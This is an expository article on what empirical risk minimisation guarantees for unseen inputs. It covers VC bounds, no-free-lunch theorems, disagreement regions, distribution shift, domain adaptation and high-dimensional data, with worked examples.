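# Empirical risk minimisation and unseen inputs: what low training error does and does not guarantee

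## What does empirical risk minimisation promise?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the principle of choosing, from a given set of candidate models, one with the lowest average error on a sample of training data. Most supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with correct answers, follows it in some form. So does much of statistics, since least squares and maximum likelihood are both special cases, as Vladimir Vapnik observed in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced ERM, together with the first general bounds on its error, in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. They had a draft by July 1966 and published the proofs in 1971 in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. In 1984, Leslie Valiant introduced the closely related theory of probably approximately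 correct (PAC) learning, which concerns how many examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability.

People train models to use them on inputs outside the training sample. ERM theory includes proofs that results on the sample carry over to new inputs, provided that the new inputs come from the same source as the sample and the user cares about the average error over that source.

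### The set-up

Suppose a program reads medical scans and reports whether each one shows a certain abnormality. Its *input space* is the set of all inputs it could ever receive, which here means every possible grid of pixel values, including grids of pure static that no scanner would produce. The *label* of an input is the correct answer for it, yes or no. A model, or *hypothesis*, is a function $f$ that assigns an answer to every point of the input space.

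The training sample consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ of inputs and labels. The theory treats them as independent draws from a single fixed distribution $P$, the *training distribution*, which the learner knows only through the sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that $P$ can be any probability distribution, but that independence is a strong assumption. In drug discovery, for instance, testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose by hand which to test, and the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

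The *support* of $P$ is the part of the input space where $P$ can produce examples, and it is usually much smaller than the whole space. Formally, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. The support includes real scans but not static.

A *loss function* $\ell$ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss on a new example from $P$:

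$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

With zero-one loss this is the probability that the model mislabels the next draw. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What the learner can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the sample:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With zero-one loss, the empirical risk $\hat R_n$ is the training error, the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. ERM minimises the empirical risk in place of the true risk. It returns a function with the lowest $\hat R_n$ from a *hypothesis class* $\mathcal F$, the set of functions from which the learner may choose, such as all straight-line boundaries or all settings of the weights of a particular neural network.

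### From one model to a whole class

Suppose first that someone fixes a model before looking at any data. Each training example is then an independent trial on which the model errs with probability $R(f)$, and the training error is the observed frequency of errors. By the law of large numbers the frequency approaches the probability as $n$ grows. An inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding gives the speed:

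$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 examples, the chance that training error and risk differ by five percentage points or more is at most about 1.3%. The arithmetic is the same as for a poll, and it does not depend on the size of the input space.

But ERM uses the data to pick its model. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example of how this can fail. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread uniformly over the interval [0, 1], with label −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. A classifier stores the training sample, returns the stored label whenever an input exactly matches a training input, and returns +1 for everything else. Its training error is zero, so no function can beat it by the standard of ERM. But a new input almost never matches a stored one, so the classifier almost always returns +1 and is wrong on half of all new inputs. This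 is no better than random guessing, and no amount of further data from the same source would improve it.

The problem with the classifier on [0, 1] is that the data had no influence on its predictions away from the training points. Storing the training labels does no harm in itself. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that runs ERM and then replaces the chosen hypothesis's predictions at the training points with the memorised labels. When each input has one fixed label and any two hypotheses in the class differ on a bounded number of inputs, the number of examples this learner needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the general theory without those conditions.

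Ruling out such cases requires training error and risk to be close for every function in the class at once, so that they are close for whichever function ERM returns. This is called *uniform convergence*. Vapnik and Chervonenkis open their paper with the step that leads to it, extending Bernoulli's theorem on the frequency of a single event to the frequencies of a whole class of events estimated from one sample. For a finite class of $m$ functions, adding the bounds for each function shows that the chance of training error and risk differing by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one of them is at most $2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With a million functions, 1,000 examples and the same five-point margin, this bound is far above 1 and therefore useless. With 5,000 examples it is about 0.00003.

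Most useful classes are infinite, so a bound for them needs a measure of size other than the number of functions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, which turns a question about the whole distribution into one about $2n$ points. Functions that agree on all of these points count as one, and even an infinite class can label the points in only finitely many ways.

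How fast the number of patterns grows depends on the class's *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the size $d$ of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear rules in $k$ dimensions have VC dimension $k+1$. On a sample of $n \ge d$ points, the class can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns. For lines and 100 points, this is fewer than 750,000, out of about $10^{30}$ conceivable labellings. Uniform convergence follows because this bound grows only polynomially in $n$, while the probability bound in Hoeffding's inequality shrinks exponentially.

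For binary classification, the risk of the model that ERM returns approaches the lowest risk in the class for every training distribution if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. A class that contains every memorising classifier of the kind above can label any finite set of points in any way, so its VC dimension is infinite.

### The classic bound

The best-known guarantee concerns *consistent hypotheses*, the members of the class that label every training example correctly. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved it in 1989, and Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate it in the following form. Suppose that some member of the class gives the true label everywhere. Then there is a constant $C$ such that, with

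$$n \ge \frac{C\,d}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

independent training examples, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that every consistent hypothesis has risk at most $\varepsilon$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the "approximately" in Valiant's phrase. The "probably" is $\delta$, which allows for the occasional freak sample. Apart from the logarithm, the number of examples grows as the VC dimension divided by the error tolerance.

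That rate is close to the best any learner can achieve. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) cites a lower bound of $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With a VC dimension of 1,001 and a tolerance of 1%, any learner needs at least 3,125 examples to guarantee success on every distribution. Hanneke removed the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with a learner that takes a majority vote among many classifiers, each fitted to an overlapping part of the sample. Plain ERM cannot avoid that factor in general. If no member of the class is perfect, the required number of examples grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance quadruples the number needed instead of doubling it.

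The bound applies to every consistent hypothesis at once, so a learner with enough data may pick any of them and still have low risk. But Vapnik warned that if the number of examples is small relative to the VC dimension, even zero training error guarantees little. Aaronson and colleagues note that modern neural networks typically have far too large a VC dimension, and far too small a sample, for the standard theorems to explain how well they do. The evidence that a large network has a low error rate on fresh data from its training distribution therefore comes almost entirely from testing it on held-out examples rather than from the theorem.

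Both the theorem and the held-out measurement rely on the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the training distribution. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to an exam that contains only the types of problem covered in class.

### An average weighted by the training distribution

Risk is an average, and the training distribution supplies the weights. For any region $A$ of the input space,

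$$R(f) = P(A)\cdot R(f \mid A) + \big(1 - P(A)\big)\cdot R(f \mid \text{not } A)$$

where $R(f \mid A)$ is the model's expected loss on examples that fall in $A$. If $A$ is rare under $P$, the model's behaviour there hardly affects the total.

Suppose that one scan in 1,000 at the hospital that supplied the training data comes from an unusual type of scanner, so that $A$ has probability 0.001, and that the sample has 1,000 scans. The chance that none of them falls in $A$ is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. A model that is wrong on every input in $A$ and right on every other input has a risk of 0.1%, and its training error is exactly zero in more than a third of all samples. A held-out test set from the same hospital would give little sign of a problem, since it would contain an average of one error per 1,000 scans. If a second hospital, where 30% of scans come from the unusual scanner, installs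 the model, the model will be wrong on 30% of inputs there, even though its risk at the first hospital is still 0.1%.

A difference like this between the training distribution and the distribution in use is called a *distribution shift*. Aaronson and colleagues extend the classic bound to some shifts using the weight ratio, a quantity from earlier work on domain adaptation. It is the smallest ratio of training probability to probability in use among all events whose probability in use is at least the error tolerance. In the scanner example, if the relative frequencies of scans within each type stay the same, the weight ratio is 0.001 divided by 0.3, or 1/300. To guarantee a given error rate at the second hospital, the training procedure has to reach an error rate 300 times lower at the first. The bound then requires slightly more than 300 times as many examples, because of its logarithmic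 term. The guarantee therefore still holds under this kind of shift, but few projects could obtain enough examples to use it.

An average can also mislead without any shift. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, observes that a deployed system meets a finite number of cases, and if they are few, its losses on them may be much larger than its risk. A clinic that uses a diagnostic model on a handful of patients has reason to care about the worst error among them, and a low average error over a population it will never see offers limited reassurance.

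### Unsampled regions and regions outside the support

The scanner region was unseen in the sense that the training distribution could have produced scans from it but, in 37% of samples, produced none. Such a region is an *unsampled region*, a part of the support that contains no training example. The classic bound limits the total probability of all inputs on which a consistent hypothesis is wrong, including those in unsampled regions, but does not identify them. A model can therefore fail throughout a region of probability 0.001 and still meet any error tolerance of 0.1% or more.

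Small regions missed by the sample can together hold much of the probability. Suppose the support consists of 1,000 regions like the one above, all equally probable. A sample of 1,000 examples will miss about 368 of them on average, which together hold 37% of the probability. If the hypothesis class can label each region independently, some hypothesis has zero training error but is wrong in every missed region, so its risk is about 37%. The theorem still holds, because such a class has a VC dimension of at least 1,000 and needs a much larger sample. With 10,000 examples, the expected share of missed probability falls below 0.005%. Ben-David and colleagues use a construction of this type to show how many examples their problem requires. They spread a small amount of probability evenly over a large set of points, so that a learner can memorise everything it sees and all the difficulty lies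 in the unsampled part of the support. The number of regions to cover depends heavily on the number of input dimensions.

*Regions outside the support* contribute no training examples, however large the sample. Suppose the input space in the earlier example is the whole real line, while the training inputs still lie between 0 and 1. One rule answers +1 for every number from 0.5 upwards. Another gives the same answers up to 1 but −1 for everything above it, so the two disagree on the input 2. Both have zero training error on every possible sample and zero risk, since the training distribution gives no weight to anything above 1. The classic bound therefore guarantees low risk for both, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. The extension to shifted distributions doesn't help, because the weight ratio can fall to zero, and the required number of examples is then infinite. Aaronson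 and colleagues concede that most of the shifts that matter in practice are of this kind.

Varshney also distinguishes training data that come from the wrong distribution from training data that come from the right one but miss its sparsely populated parts. In those parts, he writes, the learned function depends completely on the *inductive bias*, whatever makes the learner prefer one hypothesis that fits the data to another. The same is true outside the training distribution's support, but more data from that distribution would eventually reach the sparse parts and would never reach anything outside the support.

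In practice it can be hard to know which kind one is dealing with. If a sample of 1,000 contains nothing from a region named in advance, the region's probability may be zero, but by the usual 95% standard it may also be as high as about 0.3%, three times that of the scanner region.

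## Why does a perfect fit leave labels elsewhere undetermined?

The two rules that disagree on the input 2 both have zero training error because empirical risk depends only on a model's answers at the training inputs. In the formula for $\hat R_n(f)$, the function $f$ appears only through the $n$ values $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. Two models that agree at all the training inputs therefore have equal empirical risk, whatever they do elsewhere, and ERM gives no reason to prefer either. This holds for any loss function that scores one example at a time, both in unsampled regions within the support and outside it.

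It does not follow that every label elsewhere is open. In a restricted hypothesis class the answers at different inputs are linked, and the class may contain no function that differs from the chosen one at just one new input. What a perfect fit settles depends on which members of the class achieve it. These are the consistent hypotheses, and learning theorists also call the set of them the version space:

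$$V = \{f \in \mathcal F : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two consistent hypotheses give different labels:

$$D = \{x : f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some } f, g \in V\}$$

A training input never belongs to the disagreement region $D$, because every hypothesis in the consistent set $V$ gives it its training label. Each further example can only remove hypotheses from $V$, so $D$ can shrink but never grow.

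### A class that contains every labelling

Suppose each input records 10 yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient has each of 10 symptoms, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. Let the hypothesis class contain every way of labelling them 0 or 1, and let the training sample give the labels of 100 different inputs. A function that fits those 100 labels can take either value at each of the other 924 inputs, so $2^{924}$ hypotheses, a number with 279 digits, fit the sample perfectly.

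Exactly half of the consistent hypotheses assign the label 1 to any given unlabelled input, because each can be paired with one that assigns 0 there and matches it everywhere else. The disagreement region therefore consists of all 924 unlabelled inputs. A 101st example would halve the number of consistent hypotheses, but the rest would still split evenly at each of the other 923 inputs. Even with 1,023 labels, the last would be undetermined. Similarity to labelled inputs does not change this. If a patient has 10 neighbours in the sample, each differing by a single symptom and each labelled 1, half of the consistent hypotheses still label that patient 0.

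In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer used counts of possible labelings to derive results about learning algorithms, now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and the learner has to predict which ones are tasty. Once it has seen labels for six bowls, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever classifier the learner returns, it gets both bowls right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one case, so its average error on the unseen bowls is one half.

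The same argument applies in general. Suppose that every possible true labelling, or *target*, is equally likely. Whatever label a learner gives an unseen input, half of the targets that fit the training data disagree with it. Every learner therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs, averaged over all targets. Few targets allow much better accuracy than this. In the 10-feature example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a given classifier would label 60% or more of the 924 unseen inputs correctly for fewer than one in 100 million of the consistent targets.

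Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, the standard method of cross-validation, which picks the model with the best results on held-out parts of the data, is no better justified than picking the model with the worst results.

These theorems concern the error on inputs outside the sample, which Wolpert calls off-training-set error, whereas ordinary risk also counts inputs in the sample. If all 1,024 inputs are equally probable, a learner that memorises its 100 labels has an expected risk of about 45%, although its expected off-training-set error is 50%. The two measures are nearly equal when the sample covers a tiny part of the input space.

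### Real targets are not uniformly distributed

One objection is that nobody has reason to think all targets are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and describe the uniform distribution over targets as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Under this distribution, the labels are independent tosses of a fair coin. Even after a hundred labels of 1 in a row, the chance that a new input is labelled 1 is still one half. The uniform distribution therefore implies that the training data carry no information about the labels of other inputs.

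The uniform distribution also gives almost all its weight to labellings without any pattern. A labelling of 1,024 inputs is a string of 1,024 bits. Fewer than $2^{1004}$ strings are shorter than 1,004 bits, so fewer than one labelling in a million has a description that saves more than 20 bits. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) build on this kind of reasoning to argue that a single bias, towards targets with short descriptions, allows an algorithm to succeed in every problem domain of interest. They also give a classification algorithm that performs well on all compressible targets under assumptions they consider reasonable. A learner with this bias does worse than chance on some patternless targets, but few people would care about its performance on those.

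The objection defeats the claim that all learners are equally good, but not the weaker claim that every learner does badly on some target for which another function (the target itself) has zero risk. The proof in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) draws the target uniformly at random, so a learner errs with probability one half at each point outside the sample. If the sample leaves at least half of the inputs unseen and all inputs are equally probable, the expected risk is at least one quarter. Because this is an average over targets, the learner's risk must be at least one quarter on at least one of them. The proof uses the uniform distribution only to show that such a target exists, so the weaker claim does not depend on any distribution over targets.

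Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that no universal learner works from data alone, and that every rule mapping data to predictions has an inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows the role of that bias by writing off-training-set performance as a sum over all possible targets. Each term multiplies a factor describing the learner by the probability of the target given the training set. A learner generalises to the extent that these two factors match.

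Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that ERM takes two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class, and that the user states a bias by choosing the class. The guarantees of learning theory are relative to that choice. Once someone has chosen a class, the guarantees give a reason to minimise empirical risk rather than maximise it, but they don't give a reason for choosing that class.

### Threshold rules on a line

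With a small hypothesis class, a perfect fit can determine the labels of inputs very far from the data. For example, threshold rules on the real line assign −1 below some number $t$ and +1 from $t$ upwards. Suppose the sample contains 0.4 with label −1 and 0.6 with label +1, with no training inputs between them. The consistent hypotheses are the rules with $t$ above 0.4 and at most 0.6. They all assign +1 to one million and −1 to minus one million, but they disagree at 0.5, which is only 0.1 from each of two training examples. The disagreement region is the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, and all the consistent rules agree on the rest of the line.

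A label is therefore left open when consistent hypotheses in the class disagree on it, however far the input is from the data. The rule from the previous section that outputs +1 up to 1 and −1 beyond it is not a threshold rule. If the class also contains rules of this sort, which output +1 only on an interval, the disagreement region grows to include every point to the right of the largest training input. The sample and its distance from the input one million are unchanged, but the class now contains consistent hypotheses that differ there.

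The example also shows how unseen inputs inside the training range differ from those outside it. If training inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the true threshold is 0.5, the gap around the threshold has an expected width of about 0.002 after 1,000 examples and keeps shrinking as more are added. Adding examples doesn't reduce the disagreement between interval rules above 1, because no training input falls there.

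When the training labels are correct and there are only two possible answers, zero training error guarantees nothing about the label of a particular input if and only if that input lies in the disagreement region. For any other input, all consistent hypotheses give the same answer, which is right provided that the true labelling belongs to the class. If it does not, they can all be wrong together. For example, if the true rule is an interval that ends at 1, every consistent threshold rule gives the same wrong answer at one million, so agreement alone does not show that an answer is right.

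The classic bound limits average error but does not determine individual labels. It still applies in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, but not outside the support. Where consistent hypotheses disagree outside the support, neither individual labels nor average error is guaranteed. One possible response is abstention, in which a model declines to answer where consistent hypotheses disagree.

### Cats, pixels and grue

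The problem in the interval example also arises in image classification. Aaronson and colleagues imagine training a neural network to tell cats from dogs, using photos that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. Let $x$ be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if the corner pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule returns $x$. Another rule returns $x \oplus y$ ("$x$ XOR $y$"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The rules agree whenever the corner pixel is red, as it is in every training photo, but the second rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat when the pixel is yellow.

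Both rules fit any number of training photos perfectly, and a neural network can represent one almost as easily as the other. Photos with yellow corners lie outside the support of the training distribution, and the two rules disagree on every one of them. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that no one seriously expects a practical system to fail in this way, but they argue that the learning theory of the 1980s cannot explain why it does not.

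The problem goes back to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Suppose "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypotheses that emeralds are green and that emeralds are grue equally well. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict from 2030 onwards, for which there are no observations yet.

Goodman argued that Occam's razor does not settle the choice between "green" and "grue", because simplicity depends on the language. In English, "green" is simpler because "grue" mentions a date for which there is no evidence. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would find "green" more complicated, since they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. The pixel example has the same symmetry. If a network's parameters made $z = x \oplus y$ easy to express, the distinction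 between cats and dogs would have to be expressed as $z \oplus y$, and a learner that prefers simple rules would wrongly choose $z$.

Lattimore and Hutter's universal bias is limited in what it can settle, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, so the choice of language hardly matters when comparing a highly regular target with a patternless one. But the descriptions of "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner" differ very little in length, so switching languages can reverse which is shorter.

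Aaronson and colleagues conclude that whether a learner succeeds outside its training distribution depends on which hypotheses it favours by default, as well as on the training distribution, the distribution in use, the sample and the hypothesis class. They propose favouring hypotheses that depend on few input features, and give a theorem about when this suffices.

### What if the training region keeps growing?

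So far the training region has been fixed. A model that learns addition from numbers of up to five digits could then receive six-digit numbers, then seven-digit ones, and the rule might become clear at some point. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study when this happens. Their input space is infinite, but its members can be listed in order, as all finite strings of digits can. A *hierarchy* is a sequence of finite training regions, each containing the one before, that eventually covers every input. At each level the learner receives the correct label of every input in the region, and it succeeds if it returns the target exactly on the whole input space. There is no sampling or noise, so the learner can fail only because some inputs lie outside the region.

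They distinguish four goals by what the number of levels needed for success may depend on. The table gives the results for classes with more than two hypotheses.

| Goal | The level needed may depend on | Classes that meet the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | the target and the hierarchy | countable classes |
| A2 | the hierarchy only | finite classes |
| A3 | the target only | none |
| A4 | neither | none |

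A class is countable if its members can be put in a list. Every class of computable functions is countable, so goal A1 excludes almost nothing of practical interest. The proof uses a learner that goes down the list and returns the first hypothesis that fits all labels so far. Each wrong hypothesis ahead of the target differs from it at some input, and the hierarchy eventually reaches that input. For the converse, each target must be the learner's output on some finite set of labelled inputs, and since there are only countably many such sets, there are only countably many targets.

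A1 is a weak goal, however, because the level at which the learner succeeds depends on the unknown target, so nobody can tell when it has succeeded. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a class of functions on the positive integers. One function is 0 everywhere, and each of the others is 1 at a single number and 0 elsewhere. If the target is 0 everywhere and the learner has that function first on its list, the learner is right from the first level. It is right because of the order of its list, since at every level infinitely many of the other functions still fit the data, and every number not yet reached remains in the disagreement region. A non-empty disagreement region therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not mean the learner is wrong.

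Goal A2 requires one level of the hierarchy that suffices for every target in the class. If the class is finite, such a level exists, because each pair of hypotheses differs at some input and the hierarchy eventually includes a distinguishing input for every pair. If the class is infinite, no finite region suffices, because $k$ inputs allow only $2^k$ labellings, so at least two hypotheses must agree on all $k$ inputs.

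For some hypothesis classes, the labels in a finite region determine infinitely many others, as they did for the threshold rules. Yang and colleagues cite a result of Chen, Ma and Li (2025) on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. If the target is an automaton with at most $q$ states, the labels of all strings of length up to $2q-2$ determine it among all such automata. For 10 states and a two-letter alphabet, the labels of about 524,000 strings of up to 18 letters determine the label of every longer string.

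But this result depends on presenting strings in order of length. Goals A3 and A4 require a level that works for every hierarchy, and on an infinite input space no class with more than two hypotheses can meet either goal. Among any three hypotheses, at least two agree at each input, because there are only two possible labels. There are only three pairs, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can put as many of those inputs as it likes at the start of the hierarchy. Until they run out, the learner receives the same data whichever member of the pair is the target, so it returns the same answer and must be wrong about one of them.

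Yang and colleagues call this result a no-free-lunch theorem for domain generalisation. However small such a class is, and however many training inputs there are, those inputs can be chosen so that no learner can identify every target. The classical no-free-lunch theorems depend on a very rich class, and restricting the class would have removed the difficulty in the 10-feature example. Here, no restriction short of cutting the class to two hypotheses removes it. Tolerating a small error does not help either if every input has some probability in use, because an adversary can also postpone inputs that account for a substantial share of that probability.

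The adversary is a demanding test, since in practice nobody arranges training data to hide the difference between two hypotheses. But the theorem shows that a guarantee needs an assumption about how the training inputs relate to the other inputs, as well as one about the model class. For example, a proof that a model class generalises from short strings to long ones does not show that it generalises from easy problems to hard ones.

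### Full and partial support

Yang and colleagues also return to random sampling, where the same argument becomes one about the support. Let $P$ be the training distribution, as before, and let $Q$ be the distribution in use, which may be different. Suppose first that $P$ has full support, meaning that every input has positive probability, and that the class is finite. Then for any error tolerance and any confidence level below certainty, some finite sample size suffices for every target in the class. Since any two hypotheses differ somewhere, the set on which they differ has positive probability under $P$. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest of these probabilities. With $m$ hypotheses and $n$ examples, the chance that the sample misses at least one of these sets is at most

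$$m(m-1)(1-\alpha)^n$$

which tends to zero. If the sample misses none of them, only the target fits the data, and the learner makes no errors under any $Q$ at all.

The required sample size can be very large. With 10 hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.001$, about 7,500 examples bring the chance of a miss below 5%. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the same calculation gives about 7.5 million. Full support ensures that disagreements will eventually appear in the sample, and $\alpha$ determines how many examples this takes.

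The companion theorem concerns partial support. For any class with at least three hypotheses, and any $Q$ that gives every input positive probability, there is a training distribution $P$ with infinite support such that, for every learner and any number of examples, some target makes the learner's error under $Q$ exceed a fixed positive level at least half the time. The proof again uses two hypotheses that agree on infinitely many inputs and lets $P$ produce only those inputs, so the learner's data are the same under both targets. Wherever the two hypotheses differ, the learner's answer is wrong for one of them, so its two error rates add up to at least the probability under $Q$ of the set on which they differ.

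This theorem shows that some partial supports leave labels elsewhere undetermined, but not that all of them do. The proof for full support still works if, for every pair of distinct hypotheses, $P$ gives positive probability to at least one input on which they differ. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that the size of the support is not the relevant condition. Two points may be enough for one hypothesis class, while an infinite support may not help with another.

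### A bound that compares two distributions

These results ask whether the training data can ever reveal a disagreement. An older approach, known as domain adaptation, asks how much more probable disagreements are in use than in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from the labelled email of existing users and then has to work for a new user, whose email differs. Their main bound states that for every hypothesis $h$ in the class,

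$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac12 d(P, Q) + \lambda$$

Here $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the risks under the two distributions. The divergence $d$ depends on the sets where two hypotheses in the class, consistent or not, give different labels:

$$\tfrac12 d(P,Q) = \sup_{f,g \in \mathcal F} \Big| \Pr_{x\sim P}[f(x) \neq g(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim Q}[f(x) \neq g(x)] \Big|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error, which is the lowest sum of the two risks that any single hypothesis in the class achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no hypothesis in the class works well in both settings.

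To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the hypothesis with the lowest joint error. First, if $h$ is wrong on an input drawn from $Q$, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two disagree, so $R_Q(h)$ is at most $R_Q(h^*)$ plus the probability that they disagree under $Q$. Second, that probability exceeds the probability that they disagree under $P$ by at most half the divergence. Third, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree on an input drawn from $P$ only if one of them is wrong there, which has probability at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

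An advantage of the bound is that estimating the divergence requires no labels from the new setting. One mixes unlabelled inputs from the two distributions and trains a classifier to tell which distribution each input came from, based on whether two hypotheses disagree on it. The more accurate the best such classifier is, the larger the divergence. Finding the best one exactly is intractable for most useful classes, so Ben-David and colleagues approximate it. Sampling error adds another term. For a class of VC dimension 10, at 95% confidence, this term is about 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and about 0.07 with a million.

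In the example of the two hospitals, the model disagrees with the true labelling only on scans from the unusual scanner, which make up 0.1% of scans at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so half the divergence is 29.9%. If the true labelling is in the class, the joint error is zero and the bound on the risk at the second hospital is 30%, exactly the model's error rate there. Unlike the guarantee based on the weight ratio, this bound could not fall below 29.9% with more training scans, because the divergence depends on the two distributions, not on the labelled sample.

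The bound is vacuous when the class can completely separate the two distributions. Suppose all training photos have a red corner and all photos in use have a yellow one. The rules "cat" and "cat XOR yellow corner" give the same label to every photo under $P$ and opposite labels to every photo under $Q$, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%, which is true of any classifier. Aaronson and colleagues object that such bounds are vacuous even where the change is trivial and success is intuitively easy. However, no proof could tighten the bound without an additional premise, because it covers every hypothesis in the class, and one of them has zero training error but is wrong on every photo in use.

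Adding assumptions about the task does not always solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examine three: the inputs are similarly distributed in the two settings, some classifier in the class has low error in both, and each input has the same label, or the same label probabilities, in both (covariate shift). They prove that when only covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions hold, no learner with labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the new setting can guarantee low error there.

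The corner pixel shows why similar inputs are needed. Suppose the correct label depends on the animal alone in one world and is the animal XOR the pixel in another. In each world, every photo has a fixed label, and some classifier in the class is perfect on both red-corner and yellow-corner photos. The labelled red-corner photos and the unlabelled yellow-corner photos are the same in both worlds, so a learner returns the same classifier. Each of its answers on a yellow-corner photo is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rate on these photos is at least 50% in at least one world. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that no learner with labels from only one distribution can guarantee low error on two conflicting problems.

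Reweighting the training examples to match the unlabelled inputs is a popular correction for covariate shift, but it is also unreliable. Ben David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that a learner cannot tell apart using its training inputs, and show that reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

Another remedy is to change how the model represents its inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a representation can reduce the divergence by making the two distributions harder to tell apart. Discarding the corner pixel would do this. But in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the representation looks the same in both settings and training error is low, yet the model fails in use. The pixel rule can illustrate the same problem. Suppose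 half of the photos in each setting show cats, and the representation keeps only the value of $x \oplus y$. This value is 0 for half the photos and 1 for the other half in both settings, so the divergence is zero. A classifier that returns it makes no errors on the training distribution and is wrong on every photo in use. The problem now appears in the joint error, which is 1 and can't be estimated without labels from the new setting.

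Even when assumptions make success possible, the amount of data needed may grow with the size of the input space. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume a strong relationship between the two distributions and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the new setting. The total number of examples required still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. Most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new setting, which are often much easier to obtain, and the labelled sample then needs to grow only with the VC dimension, as usual. However, each added binary feature doubles the number of possible inputs.

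## Why does the problem grow with the number of dimensions?

Continuous measurements increase the number of possible inputs even faster than yes-or-no features do. If we scale every measurement to run from 0 to 1 and divide each range into 10 equal parts, one measurement gives 10 cells, two give 100, and ten give 10 billion. A million training examples can land in at most a million cells, so with ten measurements they reach at most 0.01% of them. Statisticians call this growth the *curse of dimensionality*.

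If the training distribution is uniform over the cube, the empty cells are unsampled regions, and reaching half of the cells would take about 7 billion examples. If the hypothesis class can label each cell independently, the training data do not determine the labels in the empty cells.

### Neighbourhoods and edges

In high dimensions, the training examples closest to an empty cell may be too far away to help label it. Suppose a learner predicts an input's label from the closest 1% of the training data. If the data are uniform over a unit cube, a sub-cube that holds 1% of them has an edge of $0.01^{1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. The edge is 0.01 on a line and 0.1 in a square, but 0.63 in 10 dimensions and 0.955 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the sub-cube therefore spans almost the full range of every measurement, and examples in it may have little in common with the input.

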